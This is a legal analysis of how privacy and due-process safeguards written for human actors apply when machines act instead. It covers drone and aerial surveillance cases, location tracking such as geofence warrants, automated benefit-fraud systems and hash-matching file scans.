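# Legal Safeguards Written for Human Actors, and What Happens When Machines Act Instead

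## What the safeguards assume about the person who acts

A legal safeguard limits what officials, professionals or businesses may do to other people, or requires them to do something first, such as asking a judge or the householder for permission, giving reasons or issuing a warning. Judges and legislators made most of these rules when only a person could search a house, sign for a shipment, treat a patient or turn down a claim for benefits. Drones, scanning software, chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence) now do part of that work. In this report, "substitution" means that a machine does a task that the makers of a legal rule assumed a person would do. Substitution may change the protection a rule gives even if its wording stays the same, because some of that protection came from the person doing the task.

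A police officer following a suspect's car across town sees what any pedestrian could see, gets tired, sometimes loses the car at a red light, and can follow only one car at a time. Software can read the number plate of every car that passes a network of cameras and store the place and time. Either method can show the police where the suspect drove on Tuesday, but the software can also show them where everybody else drove. Traditionally, that difference has not mattered under the American rule on searches. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the US Supreme Court, summarized the older precedents as holding that watching someone on a public street is not a search, with a possible exception for "dragnet-type" practices. Courts in the location-tracking cases have had to work out how far that exception reaches.

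### Five safeguards

The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. "Search" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Officers search when they intrude on someone's property to get information. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone booth, they also search when they violate a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy." Syracuse University's *Jones Excerpts* reproduce the passage in which the Supreme Court sets out both tests. Dorf on Law's *Herding Katz* (2012) explains that once conduct counts as a search, the police need probable cause and a warrant. Probable cause is a fair probability, on the known facts, that officers will find evidence or a suspect. A warrant is a judge's advance permission, based on sworn facts, that names what the officers are looking for.

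Judges attach limits to warrants, and exceeding them can have legal consequences. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), FBI agents had ten days to fit a tracking device to a car, and could use it only in the District of Columbia. They fitted it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, according to Willamette University (2011). The usual sanction for an unlawful search is suppression, which means the court keeps the evidence out of the trial. Jones's conviction was overturned because the agents had obtained their evidence unlawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service in *United States v. Jones*.

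Police can search a place or thing without a warrant if someone with authority over it voluntarily consents. This is called a consent search, and its safeguard is that an officer has to ask and the person can say no.

Agency law applies in private life and commerce. A legal agent acts for another person, the principal, under the principal's control, and can commit the principal to a contract. If the principal has led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent had the power to make a deal, the principal must honour that deal (lawyers call this apparent authority). Calling an AI system an agent does not by itself make it a legal agent.

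The duty to warn began with psychotherapists. A therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if this means breaking the patient's confidentiality.

Procedural due process is the right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to be heard when government takes away liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as property, so an agency must give notice and a hearing before it stops them, as Gilman recounts in *Code and Consequences* (2026).

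### What the person supplied

The idea of looking at these rules through substitution owes most to Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) wrote that people will substitute robots and AI agents for living things, especially humans, but only in certain ways and for certain purposes. He named this the substitution effect and described the machines as "special-purpose human beings". Partial replacement is often the whole attraction, because the buyer gets the capacity to drive, sort or fight without the rest of the human being.

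The protection a legal safeguard provides may come from something the person who acts contributes. Four such contributions recur, and legal texts seldom mention any of them.

One assumption is that the person who acts has limited time and money. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of following someone. An FBI agent of average experience costs about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 working hours, or roughly $50 an hour. Following a driver covertly takes a team, and a five-car team costs about $275 an hour, while a GPS device on the same car can cost as little as 36 cents an hour. Over the 28 days for which the agents tracked Jones, round-the-clock surveillance would cost about $185,000 with the team and about $240 with the device. These figures exclude the purchase of cars and devices, which the paper treats as spread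 over many cases. No police department would spend $185,000 on a hunch, but it might spend $240.

Lawyers often define a right by the duty it puts on others: I have a right to be left alone in some respect if other people must refrain from bothering me. Harry Surden, a legal scholar then at Stanford, pointed out in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that effort or expense can hold people back as reliably as a duty can. A fence does this by design. Other obstacles are accidents of the current state of technology, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. Court files, for example, were always public and might contain social security numbers, but to find one somebody had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for boxes of paper and read thousands of pages. Nobody passed a law against searching court files for private data because hardly anybody had the time or money to do it.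 Putting the files online in searchable form removed that constraint.

Two features of this account matter for every safeguard on the list. First, the protection disappears all at once, because conduct that was practically impossible now takes almost no effort. Second, nobody decides to remove it. If a legislature had repealed a privacy statute, the people affected would have known that they had lost a right. Surden also warns that the absence of a legal rule may only mean that nobody had needed one yet. Justice Alito made much the same observation in *Jones*, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

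Not every obstacle that has disappeared was a right worth restoring. The expense of reading court files also kept out historians and journalists. Surden accepts this, treats the choice of which interests deserve a new rule as a policy question, and suggests that the new rule can be narrower than the old obstacle. Bankston and Soltani make the bolder proposal that a tracking method should count as a search if it is ten times cheaper than the one before it. That would at least give courts something to measure, though Bankston and Soltani present the number ten as a rule of thumb.

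A person also contributes perception and judgment. A caseworker who reads a claim form can often tell a mistake from a lie, or can call the claimant and ask. Michigan's unemployment agency removed that step in 2013, when it installed a fraud-detection system called MiDAS. Over two years the agency used it to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud, with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Gilman notes, among other defects, that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, the distinction on which a finding of fraud depends. A federal appeals court later said it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that require someone to assess a claimant's intent.

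Human judgment protects people only when the person exercising it is competent and reasonably well disposed. Gilman describes how officials searched welfare recipients' homes, tested them for drugs and questioned them intrusively long before anyone automated the work. Balkin thinks a machine can outperform the person it replaces because it is an incomplete substitute; a robot carer, for example, does not tire.

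The safeguards also assume that whoever acts can be held to account. A person can take an oath, face questions in court, pay damages, lose a job or go to prison. When a program acts instead, responsibility could fall on many people. Balkin lists the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designers of the hardware and the operating system, and the programmers, and adds that later updates and add-ons by other people can make a fault very hard to trace to anyone. Balkin also expects people to claim credit for what their machines produce but stress the machines' unpredictability when something goes wrong.

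A dispute over Accurint, a LexisNexis search tool, comes close to that prediction. Legal aid lawyers found that clients were losing benefits because the tool had wrongly linked them to real estate. An investigation showed that it matched people on first and last name alone. LexisNexis maintained that the accuracy standards for consumer reporting agencies did not apply to these searches, and the Social Security Administration, by Gilman's account, used that position to deny claimants the chance to contest the findings. The claimants could not get either organisation to answer for the error, although both employ thousands of people who could have done so.

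The last thing human actors contribute is the ability to refuse. A constable can decline to break down a door, a clerk can delay an order that looks illegal, and a soldier can refuse to fire. Few legal texts rely on this, and most people usually obey their superiors, but anyone who needs many people for a bad project has to allow for the chance that some will refuse. Balkin's examples of deliberately replacing people with machines are relevant here, although they concern cost and politics. A government might prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and do not come home in body bags, so a destructive war loses less support. A company might prefer robot workers because they will not unionise. In both cases, using machines removes an opportunity for people to withhold their cooperation.

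### Rules about effects and rules about actors

If a machine lacks all four, the safeguards need not all fail together, because they depend on different things. Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, illustrates how much can depend on who or what acted. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window, courts blame the warehouse owner for poor safety practices, but if a man jumps out of the same window, they ask whether he was acting within the scope of his employment. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo argues that robots blur the line between person and instrument that courts rely on in such cases. Robots do physical things and accomplish tasks in ways that nobody anticipated, and people respond to them socially even when they know better. Calo thinks the law may need a new category, halfway between person and object.

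Balkin agrees about the blurring but proposes a different remedy. He thinks a technology's legal treatment should depend on how people use it on one another, not on any essential qualities, and that anyone dealing with a robot is dealing with whoever deployed it. The abstract of *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), posted on Balkinization, argues that while Isaac Asimov's fictional laws governed robots, the real "laws of robotics" should govern the people who use them. This seems the better starting point, since nobody can fine a program or deter it with threats. But governing the user requires attributing the machine's conduct to the user, which is much easier under some rules than others.

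*Goldberg v. Kelly* is easy to apply to automated decisions. The agency must give notice and a hearing because a family is about to lose its income, and that loss is the same whether a caseworker or a program made the decision. The duty depends on the effect on the family, so the agency cannot avoid it by attributing the decision to software.

Discrimination law works the opposite way. Gilman writes that American law generally remedies a biased outcome only if somebody intended it, and that intent is less likely and harder to prove when the bias comes from old data. A program trained on decades of unequal policing may harm Black and Hispanic claimants by flagging them more often, even though nobody at the agency or the vendor intended it. Other rules depend on the actor's status. Under the law of the sea, a vessel has rights of passage because a flag state controls the ship and its crew.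 Calo reports that maritime lawyers disagree about whether a submarine with nobody aboard is a vessel. China would have a strategic reason to say that uncrewed American submarines are not vessels.

This suggests a hypothesis to test against the cases: when a machine replaces a human actor, rules that depend on an act's effects keep working better than rules that depend on the actor's state of mind or status.

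A salvage dispute offers some early support. A company that had found the wreck of the steamship *Central America*, nearly a mile and a half down in the Atlantic, asked a court to keep its rivals away. Salvors had usually taken possession of a wreck by sending divers to it, but this company could not or would not send anyone so deep. It sent robots instead, and the court accepted them. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), drawing on Calo's study of American robot decisions, reports that the judges asked whether the salvors had located the wreck, had live images of it, had a robot beside it that could handle objects, and intended to exercise control. Possession had always depended on effective control, which a robot could provide. But the intent had to come from the people at the surface, who still decided what to take.

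Decisions are a harder case for the hypothesis, and its most useful critic here is Gilman, who teaches law at the University of Baltimore. Gilman argues that due process, privacy law and discrimination law "were shaped to restrain human actors" and are not sufficient on their own to govern automated government. Due process is the test case because it attaches to effects, so under the hypothesis it should do well. In Michigan it remained fully in force but did little for the people the agency had accused. A hearing is close to useless if nobody in the room can explain how the program reached its result, and remedies came years after the bankruptcies. In one of the lawsuits, the claimants lost to the state officials on a question of effects. The appeals court held that the officials had violated no clearly established right, because the fraud findings concerned the repayment of past benefits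 and did not cut off current ones.

A rule that guarantees a hearing can apply easily to a machine's decision and still protect people poorly, because the hearing depends on someone being able to answer questions. Gilman proposes keeping the right to contest a decision before a human adjudicator and adding requirements of fairness and accuracy at the design stage, before anyone is accused of anything.

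Some of the trouble in Michigan, however, had nothing to do with machines. Gilman notes that even before automation, hearings were adversarial and often demeaning, and there were too few lawyers for the people who needed them. About 45 percent of people accused of food stamp fraud in the United States, and 67 percent in Colorado, waive their right to a hearing and so get no benefit from a human adjudicator.

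## Watching from drones and camera networks

If the police were only looking, the law does not count it as a search, and courts will not ask whether they had a warrant or a good reason. The US Supreme Court first decided when looking from an aircraft becomes a search in two marijuana cases in the 1980s. It based its answer on what an ordinary air traveller could have seen.

### What a passenger could see

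In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police had a tip that a man was growing marijuana behind his house. Two fences, one ten feet high, hid the yard from the street. Officers flew over it in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants with the naked eye and photographed them. The Court held, five to four, that this was not a search. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that anyone flying through that public airspace could have glanced down and seen the same thing. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that air travellers catch a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of the landscape and do not circle a particular yard to inspect it.

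*Florida v. Riley* (1989) involved a helicopter at 400 feet and a greenhouse with some roof panels missing. Five Justices again found no search, but for different reasons. Four relied largely on the fact that helicopters could lawfully fly that low. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought a lawful flight could still invade privacy. She asked whether members of the public flew at that height often enough to make Riley's expectation of privacy unreasonable, and Riley had offered no evidence that they did not.

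The Justices hardly needed to mention the practical limits on the imaginary passenger in these cases, who has to travel in a large, noisy machine at a height that is safe for the people inside, and who soon moves on. A drone can hover over a garden at 100 feet with nobody aboard. Under *Riley*, whether this is a search has little to do with how private the garden is. By the reasoning of the four Justices, it is probably not a search if the drone obeys the aviation rules. By O'Connor's, the answer depends on how many other people fly drones over gardens, so homeowners would lose constitutional protection as hobby drones became more popular.

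In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court was less willing to let technology set the standard. Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to check for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court called this a search because the agents had used the device to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. It made no difference that a heat reading reveals nothing intimate, and Justice Scalia compared the agents to an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the hall rug. But Scalia limited the rule to devices that are not "in general public use". As with O'Connor's test, protection can therefore weaken as a technology becomes common, and anyone can now buy a camera drone.

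### Zoom lenses and drones

The Alaska courts had to decide whether using a high-powered zoom lens changes the result in *Ciraolo*. John McKelvey lived in an isolated area near Fairbanks, behind trees that blocked the view from the ground. According to Justia's *State of Alaska v. Mckelvey*, officers with a tip about marijuana flew over the property with such a lens, used what they saw to get a search warrant, and found marijuana plants, methamphetamine, scales, a loaded AK-47 and a large amount of cash. The trial court admitted the evidence, but the Alaska Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *John William McKelvey III v. State of Alaska* (2020).

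In Alaska's Supreme Court, the government relied on the kind of facts that had won *Ciraolo*. According to the digital rights group EFF, it argued that small planes are common throughout Alaska, that anyone could buy the camera and lens, and that aerial pictures of the land were available elsewhere. The court still held that officers need a warrant to photograph a person's property from the air with such a lens. Leary (2024), in *State v. McKelvey*, adds that the judges feared a "chilling effect" on Alaskans' sense of security if the police could observe their private lives this way.

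No judge dissented, but Chief Justice Maassen, joined by Justice Carney, would have gone further and required a warrant for any targeted surveillance of a home and its surroundings from the air, "with or without technological enhancements", as the Juneau Empire reported. That rule suits drones better, because the majority's rule about lenses leaves room for argument over magnification, and a drone that flies low enough does not need a zoom. Maassen's rule depends on whether the police picked out a particular home, which was Powell's point in 1986. The decision rests on the Alaska Constitution and is not binding outside the state.

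A Michigan case, *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, looked likely to settle the matter for drones. The township believed Todd and Heather Maxon were breaking its zoning rules by keeping too much junk on their heavily wooded land. It flew a drone over the property, took photographs and sued. In 2021 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled for the Maxons. The majority thought low, uncrewed flights aimed at one person's property differed in kind from the flights in *Ciraolo* and *Riley*. The state Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether to suppress the photographs.

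When the case returned in May 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court decided only the suppression issue, holding 7–0 that suppression was not available in a civil action of this kind. The judges also observed that the township would have trouble enforcing its zoning rules without the pictures. They wrote that "we decline to address" whether the flights were an unreasonable search (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2024). The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the ruling, *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, complains that the court "ducked" that question. Massa (2025), in *Peeping Town*, describes the case as the first in which any court considered drone surveillance under the Fourth Amendment.

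The Maxons' lawyers at the Institute for Justice protested in *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024) that the government can now deliberately violate a person's rights and still use the evidence in civil court. They are not neutral, but their claim does follow from the ruling. American courts seldom suppress evidence in civil cases, because they see suppression mainly as a way to deter police misconduct. This gap mattered less when looking into someone's yard from above required a plane and a pilot, which a township was unlikely to hire over a pile of junk. Drones make aerial inspection affordable for officials whose cases are nearly all civil.

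Legislatures have done more than the courts here. More than a dozen states require the police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence, usually with exceptions for emergencies. Florida's statute, first passed in 2013, goes further. It presumes that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy on their own land if nobody at ground level can see them, even if a drone could. It also bars evidence from unlawful drone flights in criminal prosecutions and lets property owners sue for damages. The bar on evidence would not have helped the Maxons, but they might have been able to sue.

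### Following people through public places

A driver on a public road has no fence to block the view, and for a long time that meant police could watch the car without conducting a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and used its signal to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search because anyone on those roads could have watched the car go by, but it left room for an exception for dragnet surveillance.

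In *Jones*, the GPS case, the Court reopened the question without fully answering it. Its formal ground was that agents had intruded on property by attaching a device to the suspect's car. But five Justices said in separate opinions that long-term tracking violates reasonable expectations of privacy. Justice Alito joked that the only eighteenth-century equivalent would have been a very tiny constable hiding in a coach for weeks. He would not say how long was too long, only that the agents had "surely crossed" the line before the four-week mark.

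Six years later, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted the idea. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. To reach that holding, it had to limit the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as cheques given to a bank. The majority reasoned that nobody really chooses to share their location with a phone company, since carrying a phone is close to unavoidable and location records are created automatically.

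Two features of the records troubled the Court, and neither is present when an officer follows a suspect in person. Phone companies log everyone's location, including that of people nobody suspects. The police can also search records of past movements, so they need not decide in advance whom to follow. A detective who starts following a suspect on Friday cannot observe where the suspect was the previous Tuesday.

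Baltimore's police built a very similar system using aeroplanes, which the Fourth Circuit described in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). During a six-month trial in 2020, a contractor's planes photographed about 32 square miles of the city every second, covering roughly 90 percent of it for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single pixel. Between 15 and 25 analysts on the ground tracked people only afterwards, when detectives asked about a shooting or a carjacking. The analysts traced the movements of people at the crime scene before and after the crime, and could then trace the people they met.

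The trial judge had allowed the flights because the images showed people only as anonymous dots and the planes did not fly at night, so no one could be tracked continuously from one day to the next. The full appeals court disagreed by eight votes to seven. Chief Judge Gregory pointed out that most people start and end the day at home, so analysts can often identify a dot by the house it leaves in the morning. The challengers had submitted a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four randomly chosen location points were enough to identify 95 percent of them. Gregory compared the programme to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor. The court held that accessing the data was a search and that running the programme without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

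One of the dissenters, Judge Niemeyer, called the majority opinion "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" in his 31 years on the court, according to MSBA's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*. The judges disagreed partly about whether there was anything left to decide, because the planes had stopped flying and the city had deleted most of the pictures. The majority replied that the police still had 14.2 percent of them, nearly a million cropped images connected with about 200 cases.

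An audit by the Policing Project at New York University, which the court mentioned but did not rely on, suggests that the programme's own limits had little effect. The contract provided for keeping images for 45 days, but during the first three months the contractor kept every image indefinitely. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever detectives had made a request that they could help with, which was most days.

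The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Ciraolo* if one considers only what the camera could capture at any moment, since a passenger flying over Baltimore would have seen far more than one pixel per person. But no passenger could have remembered where every person had been for the past six weeks. The court was protecting people against that record of their movements, which is probably why it held that the search occurs when officers access the data.

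### Nineteen phones, or half a billion

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a company to say whose phones were inside a given area at a given time. The police used the warrant to look for a suspect near a known place, whereas in an ordinary investigation they already have a suspect and want to know where that person was.

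A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage revealed little except that he appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached, so the police turned to Google, whose Location History service recorded the position of each user's phone about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. A magistrate approved a three-step warrant.

Google searched its records for phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery and gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The officers then chose nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those beyond the 150 metres. Finally, the officers picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighbourhood straight afterwards.

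Six Justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Justice Kagan wrote for herself and four of the others, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. She thought the case for finding a search was stronger with Location History than in *Carpenter*. Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. In her view, users also had not given the information away in any ordinary sense, because Google repeatedly prompted them to turn the service on and warned some of them that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise.

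The government's main argument was that two hours of data reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. Kagan answered that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the amendment has never been limited to cases where an intrusion "goes too far". In *Katz*, the telephone booth case, the police recorded 18 minutes of conversation. The short period also protected people less than it seemed to, because officers could choose any two hours from a record of everything.

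Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, rejected this reasoning. He asked why tracking Chatrie by computer for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without conducting one. He relied on property instead. In his view, the data was in effect Chatrie's travel diary, which was still his even though Google stored it, and the government had made Google "rummage through" it.

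To answer the same question, Kagan has to rely on the database. An officer who follows a man for two hours learns only where that man went in that time. The police in *Chatrie* got two hours of movements for each of nine people, but only because Google had recorded hundreds of millions of others. This is a good reason to treat the two methods differently. It also means that the majority's rule depends mostly on records the police never saw, even though the opinion talks about the two hours.

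Chatrie's lawyers argued in their *Opening Brief* (2026) that the warrant authorised a search of every account, making it a general warrant of the kind the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that, by Google's estimate, about 592 million accounts had the service switched on in October 2018. The lawyers argued in the alternative that the police had searched the 19 accounts. The majority held that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's data, and did not decide whether they had also searched the other accounts. Courts have dealt more often with scanned emails and images when considering whether software searches a file that no person ever opens.

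In a dissent that Justices Thomas and Barrett each joined in part, Justice Alito first objected that the decision would change nothing for Chatrie. Courts admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective, and the lower court had already upheld Chatrie's conviction on that basis. Google had also moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Alito is probably right about Chatrie's prospects, but points out that many other apps, including Starbucks's, still collect locations.

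Alito's second complaint was that Chatrie had a weaker legal claim than Carpenter. Chatrie had chosen to use an optional service, for a short time, near a public place, and each of these facts weakened his claim. If the police need a warrant for two hours of location data, Alito asked, why not for bank records, Amazon purchases or Google searches, which can reveal just as much about a person? Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed that it did not cover this case. The majority did not really answer the question about bank records, so lower courts will have to.

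The Court sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the Fourth Circuit, which must now decide whether the police had probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant described specifically enough what they could take. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unlawful immediately, because the officers chose whom to look at more closely without going back to the magistrate. The warrant said only that they would "attempt" to narrow the list. They first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted, though no law required it to.

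### Whether cost should decide

*Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* all treat the low cost of surveillance as part of the problem. Kagan wrote of police reconstructing people's movements "with no real effort". Bankston and Soltani would make cost the test, with a tenfold drop as their rule of thumb. They illustrate it with figures for federal agents following a car.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
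|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car, two agents and a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint (2009 price) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Nearly all the cost is labor, since running a car costs only about $5 an hour. The beeper reduces the team from five agents to two, but those two must keep driving. With GPS, agents spend a combined four hours fitting and removing the device, which comes to $200 of labor, and pay a $40 monthly fee. Further tracking costs nothing until the next month's fee.

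Over 28 days, a beeper makes tailing about 2.6 times cheaper, and GPS is almost 300 times cheaper than a beeper. Bankston and Soltani take this as support for their test, since it matches the results in *Knotts*, where the police won, and *Jones*, where they lost. They also argue that the test spares judges from guessing what the public expects, because anyone can look up a price, while few people know what the police can do.

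The test has problems with shorter periods. The GPS device costs $240 whether the agents use it for an hour or a month. On the same figures, beeper tracking costs $200 to set up and remove plus $105 an hour, so it takes about 21 hours to become ten times as expensive as GPS. Under the test, GPS tracking would therefore become a search sometime on the first night. If GPS were compared with the five-car team instead, it would become a search after less than nine hours. Bankston and Soltani prefer to compare each method with the previous generation of technology, but a series of improvements, each making surveillance five times cheaper, could then reduce the cost more than a hundredfold without triggering the test.

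Baltimore's planes also show how hard it is to decide what the money buys. The city's initial request was for about $3.7 million, paid by a private foundation. Divided among the roughly 200 cases that the programme assisted, this is more than $18,000 a case, enough to keep a five-car team on one driver for 67 hours. By that measure the planes were not cheap. Divided by the 1,917 hours of coverage and the city's population of nearly 600,000, it is about a third of a cent per resident per hour. Neither figure captures what the detectives valued most, the ability to trace someone's past movements, which a car team cannot do at any price.

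The Court in *Knotts* had already warned against treating police efficiency as unconstitutional in itself, and *Chatrie* makes a numerical test even less likely. In a footnote, Kagan listed questions that any limit measured in hours would raise, such as whether the clock would restart after lunch and whether state and federal investigators would each get a separate allowance. A cost limit would raise the same questions because it can be converted into a limit in hours.

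Cost is also of little help in cases about the home. The Alaska court objected to the use of a plane and a zoom lens to look over McKelvey's trees, even though this was not a cheap method. Bankston and Soltani limit their proposal to location tracking, where a drop in cost works better as evidence than as a boundary. A drop from $185,000 to $240 shows that an obstacle everyone had relied on is gone. Judges can give weight to that without deciding that the Constitution would have begun to apply at exactly $18,500.

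### Licence-plate readers

These distinctions are hardest to apply to plate readers. Each picture is no more intrusive than a glance from the pavement, since the readers photograph only cars on public roads where somebody has installed a camera. But they photograph every car that passes, and the police can search the pictures later.

Courts have so far tended to judge camera networks by the number of cameras. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts held that using four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod was not a search, but added that using enough cameras in enough places would be. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two Virginia drivers sued over a network of more than 170 cameras. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2025 but ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras could not track the whole of a person's movements.

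That decision came five months before *Chatrie*, which supports arguments on both sides. Drivers can argue that the amount of information no longer matters, and that the police are again choosing a few moments from a record of everybody. Cities can point out that Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper in that case followed a car on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. A plate reader is closer to the beeper. The drivers seem to have the stronger argument about the database, and the cities about the places it covers, but the Court did not decide in *Chatrie* which matters more.

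Counting a plate-reader network's cameras also leaves out the other systems it may be linked to. Baltimore's contract provided for linking the aerial pictures to police plate readers, street cameras and gunshot detectors. If analysts lost a car at sunset, a plate reader might find it the next morning, and they could resume tracking it from there. The trial judge had treated the systems as separate kinds of surveillance and declined to consider them together. The Fourth Circuit thought this was a mistake because detectives would use them all at once.

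## When only software has looked at a file

Email and storage companies use software to scan the files their customers upload. Much of this scanning is for spam and viruses, but some companies also look for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find. A police officer then opens a reported file, and is sometimes the first person to do so. Whether the officer needs a warrant depends on whether the software's scan counts as somebody having already looked.

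### Parcels and film boxes

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A neighbour who opens your post and takes it to the police may be committing a crime, but does not violate the amendment. Under the private search doctrine, the police may then look without a warrant at what the neighbour saw, but nothing more.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees damaged a parcel with a forklift, opened it to prepare an insurance claim and found plastic bags of white powder. They put the powder back in the box before a federal drug agent arrived. The agent reopened the box and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant to look inside, because there was a "virtual certainty" that the box held "nothing else of significance" and that looking would add nothing to what the employees had reported. The test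 was not a search either, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Michael Joseph Gasper* (2026) contrasts this with *Walter v. United States* (1980), in which 871 boxes of film reached the wrong company. Employees saw suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions on some of the boxes, and one employee held a film up to the light but could not make out the images. The FBI then spent two months watching the films on a projector without a warrant. The lead opinion in *Walter* called the screening a significant expansion of the private search, because until then "one could only draw inferences" about what the films showed.

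An officer who opens a file that software has flagged needs a warrant if the scan is like reading the label on a film box, but not if it is like seeing the powder.

### From one file to its copies

The scanning in most of these cases relies on hash values. A hash value is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same string, even if their names differ. *Brief in Opposition* (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026), written for the state of Wisconsin, compares a hash value to a vehicle identification number.

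When a Google employee opens a file and confirms that it is child sexual abuse material, the company stores the file's hash value in a database with a code for the type of content. When a customer later uploads a file, software calculates its hash value and compares it with those in the database. If two values match, Google concludes that the files are the same and sends the new one, with the code, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, without anyone opening it. The center passes such reports to the police. An officer typically opens the file, traces the account to an address with a subpoena and applies for a warrant to search the home.

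Ordinary hash matching is easy to evade, because altering a single pixel changes the whole hash value. Microsoft's PhotoDNA can still match altered files, because it divides a file into pieces and measures how similar they are to pieces of known files. A PhotoDNA match therefore means that a file closely resembles, but may not be identical to, one that somebody has seen.

### Why the courts disagree

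The federal appeals courts have split three to three on whether a hash match is a valid private search. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *United States v. Brillhart* (9 July 2026) treated it as one. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Second in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026) held that it is not, so officers generally need a warrant to open the file. *CA11* (shorthand for the Eleventh Circuit), a post on a Fourth Amendment law blog, reproduces the *Brillhart* court's explanation of the split.

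The courts that allow officers to open the file emphasise accuracy. If matching is nearly perfect, an officer who opens the file learns only what the match had already established. In the Eleventh Circuit's view, Google used a computer to "save one flesh-and-blood individual the trouble" of confirming what another had already decided.

The other three courts compare the file to a sealed envelope, whose contents nobody really knows until a person opens it. They add that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a Google employee who opened another customer's copy may have ended that customer's privacy in the file, but not this defendant's.

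The accuracy argument is about how much the officer learns, while the envelope argument is about whether anyone has opened this particular person's property, which a more accurate program cannot change. *Jacobsen* gives some support to both arguments, since the Court spoke of what the agent would learn, but the employees had already opened the same box. *Walter* helps defendants because the FBI still needed a warrant even though the descriptions on the film boxes were strong evidence of what was inside. But a hash value is calculated from the contents themselves, unlike a label, which is only somebody's statement about them. The Eleventh Circuit seems to have the better reading of "virtual certainty" where the match is exact and a person has seen the same file.

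*State v. Gasper*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided on 14 January 2026, is harder to defend on that ground. In January 2023, PhotoDNA flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's Snapchat account. Nobody at Snapchat or the national center watched it, although the center's software matched it to "visually similar files" that its staff had viewed. A state analyst was the first person to open the video, and a detective watched it later, both without a warrant. The detective then got a warrant to search Gasper's home and devices, and officers found ten illegal files on his phone.

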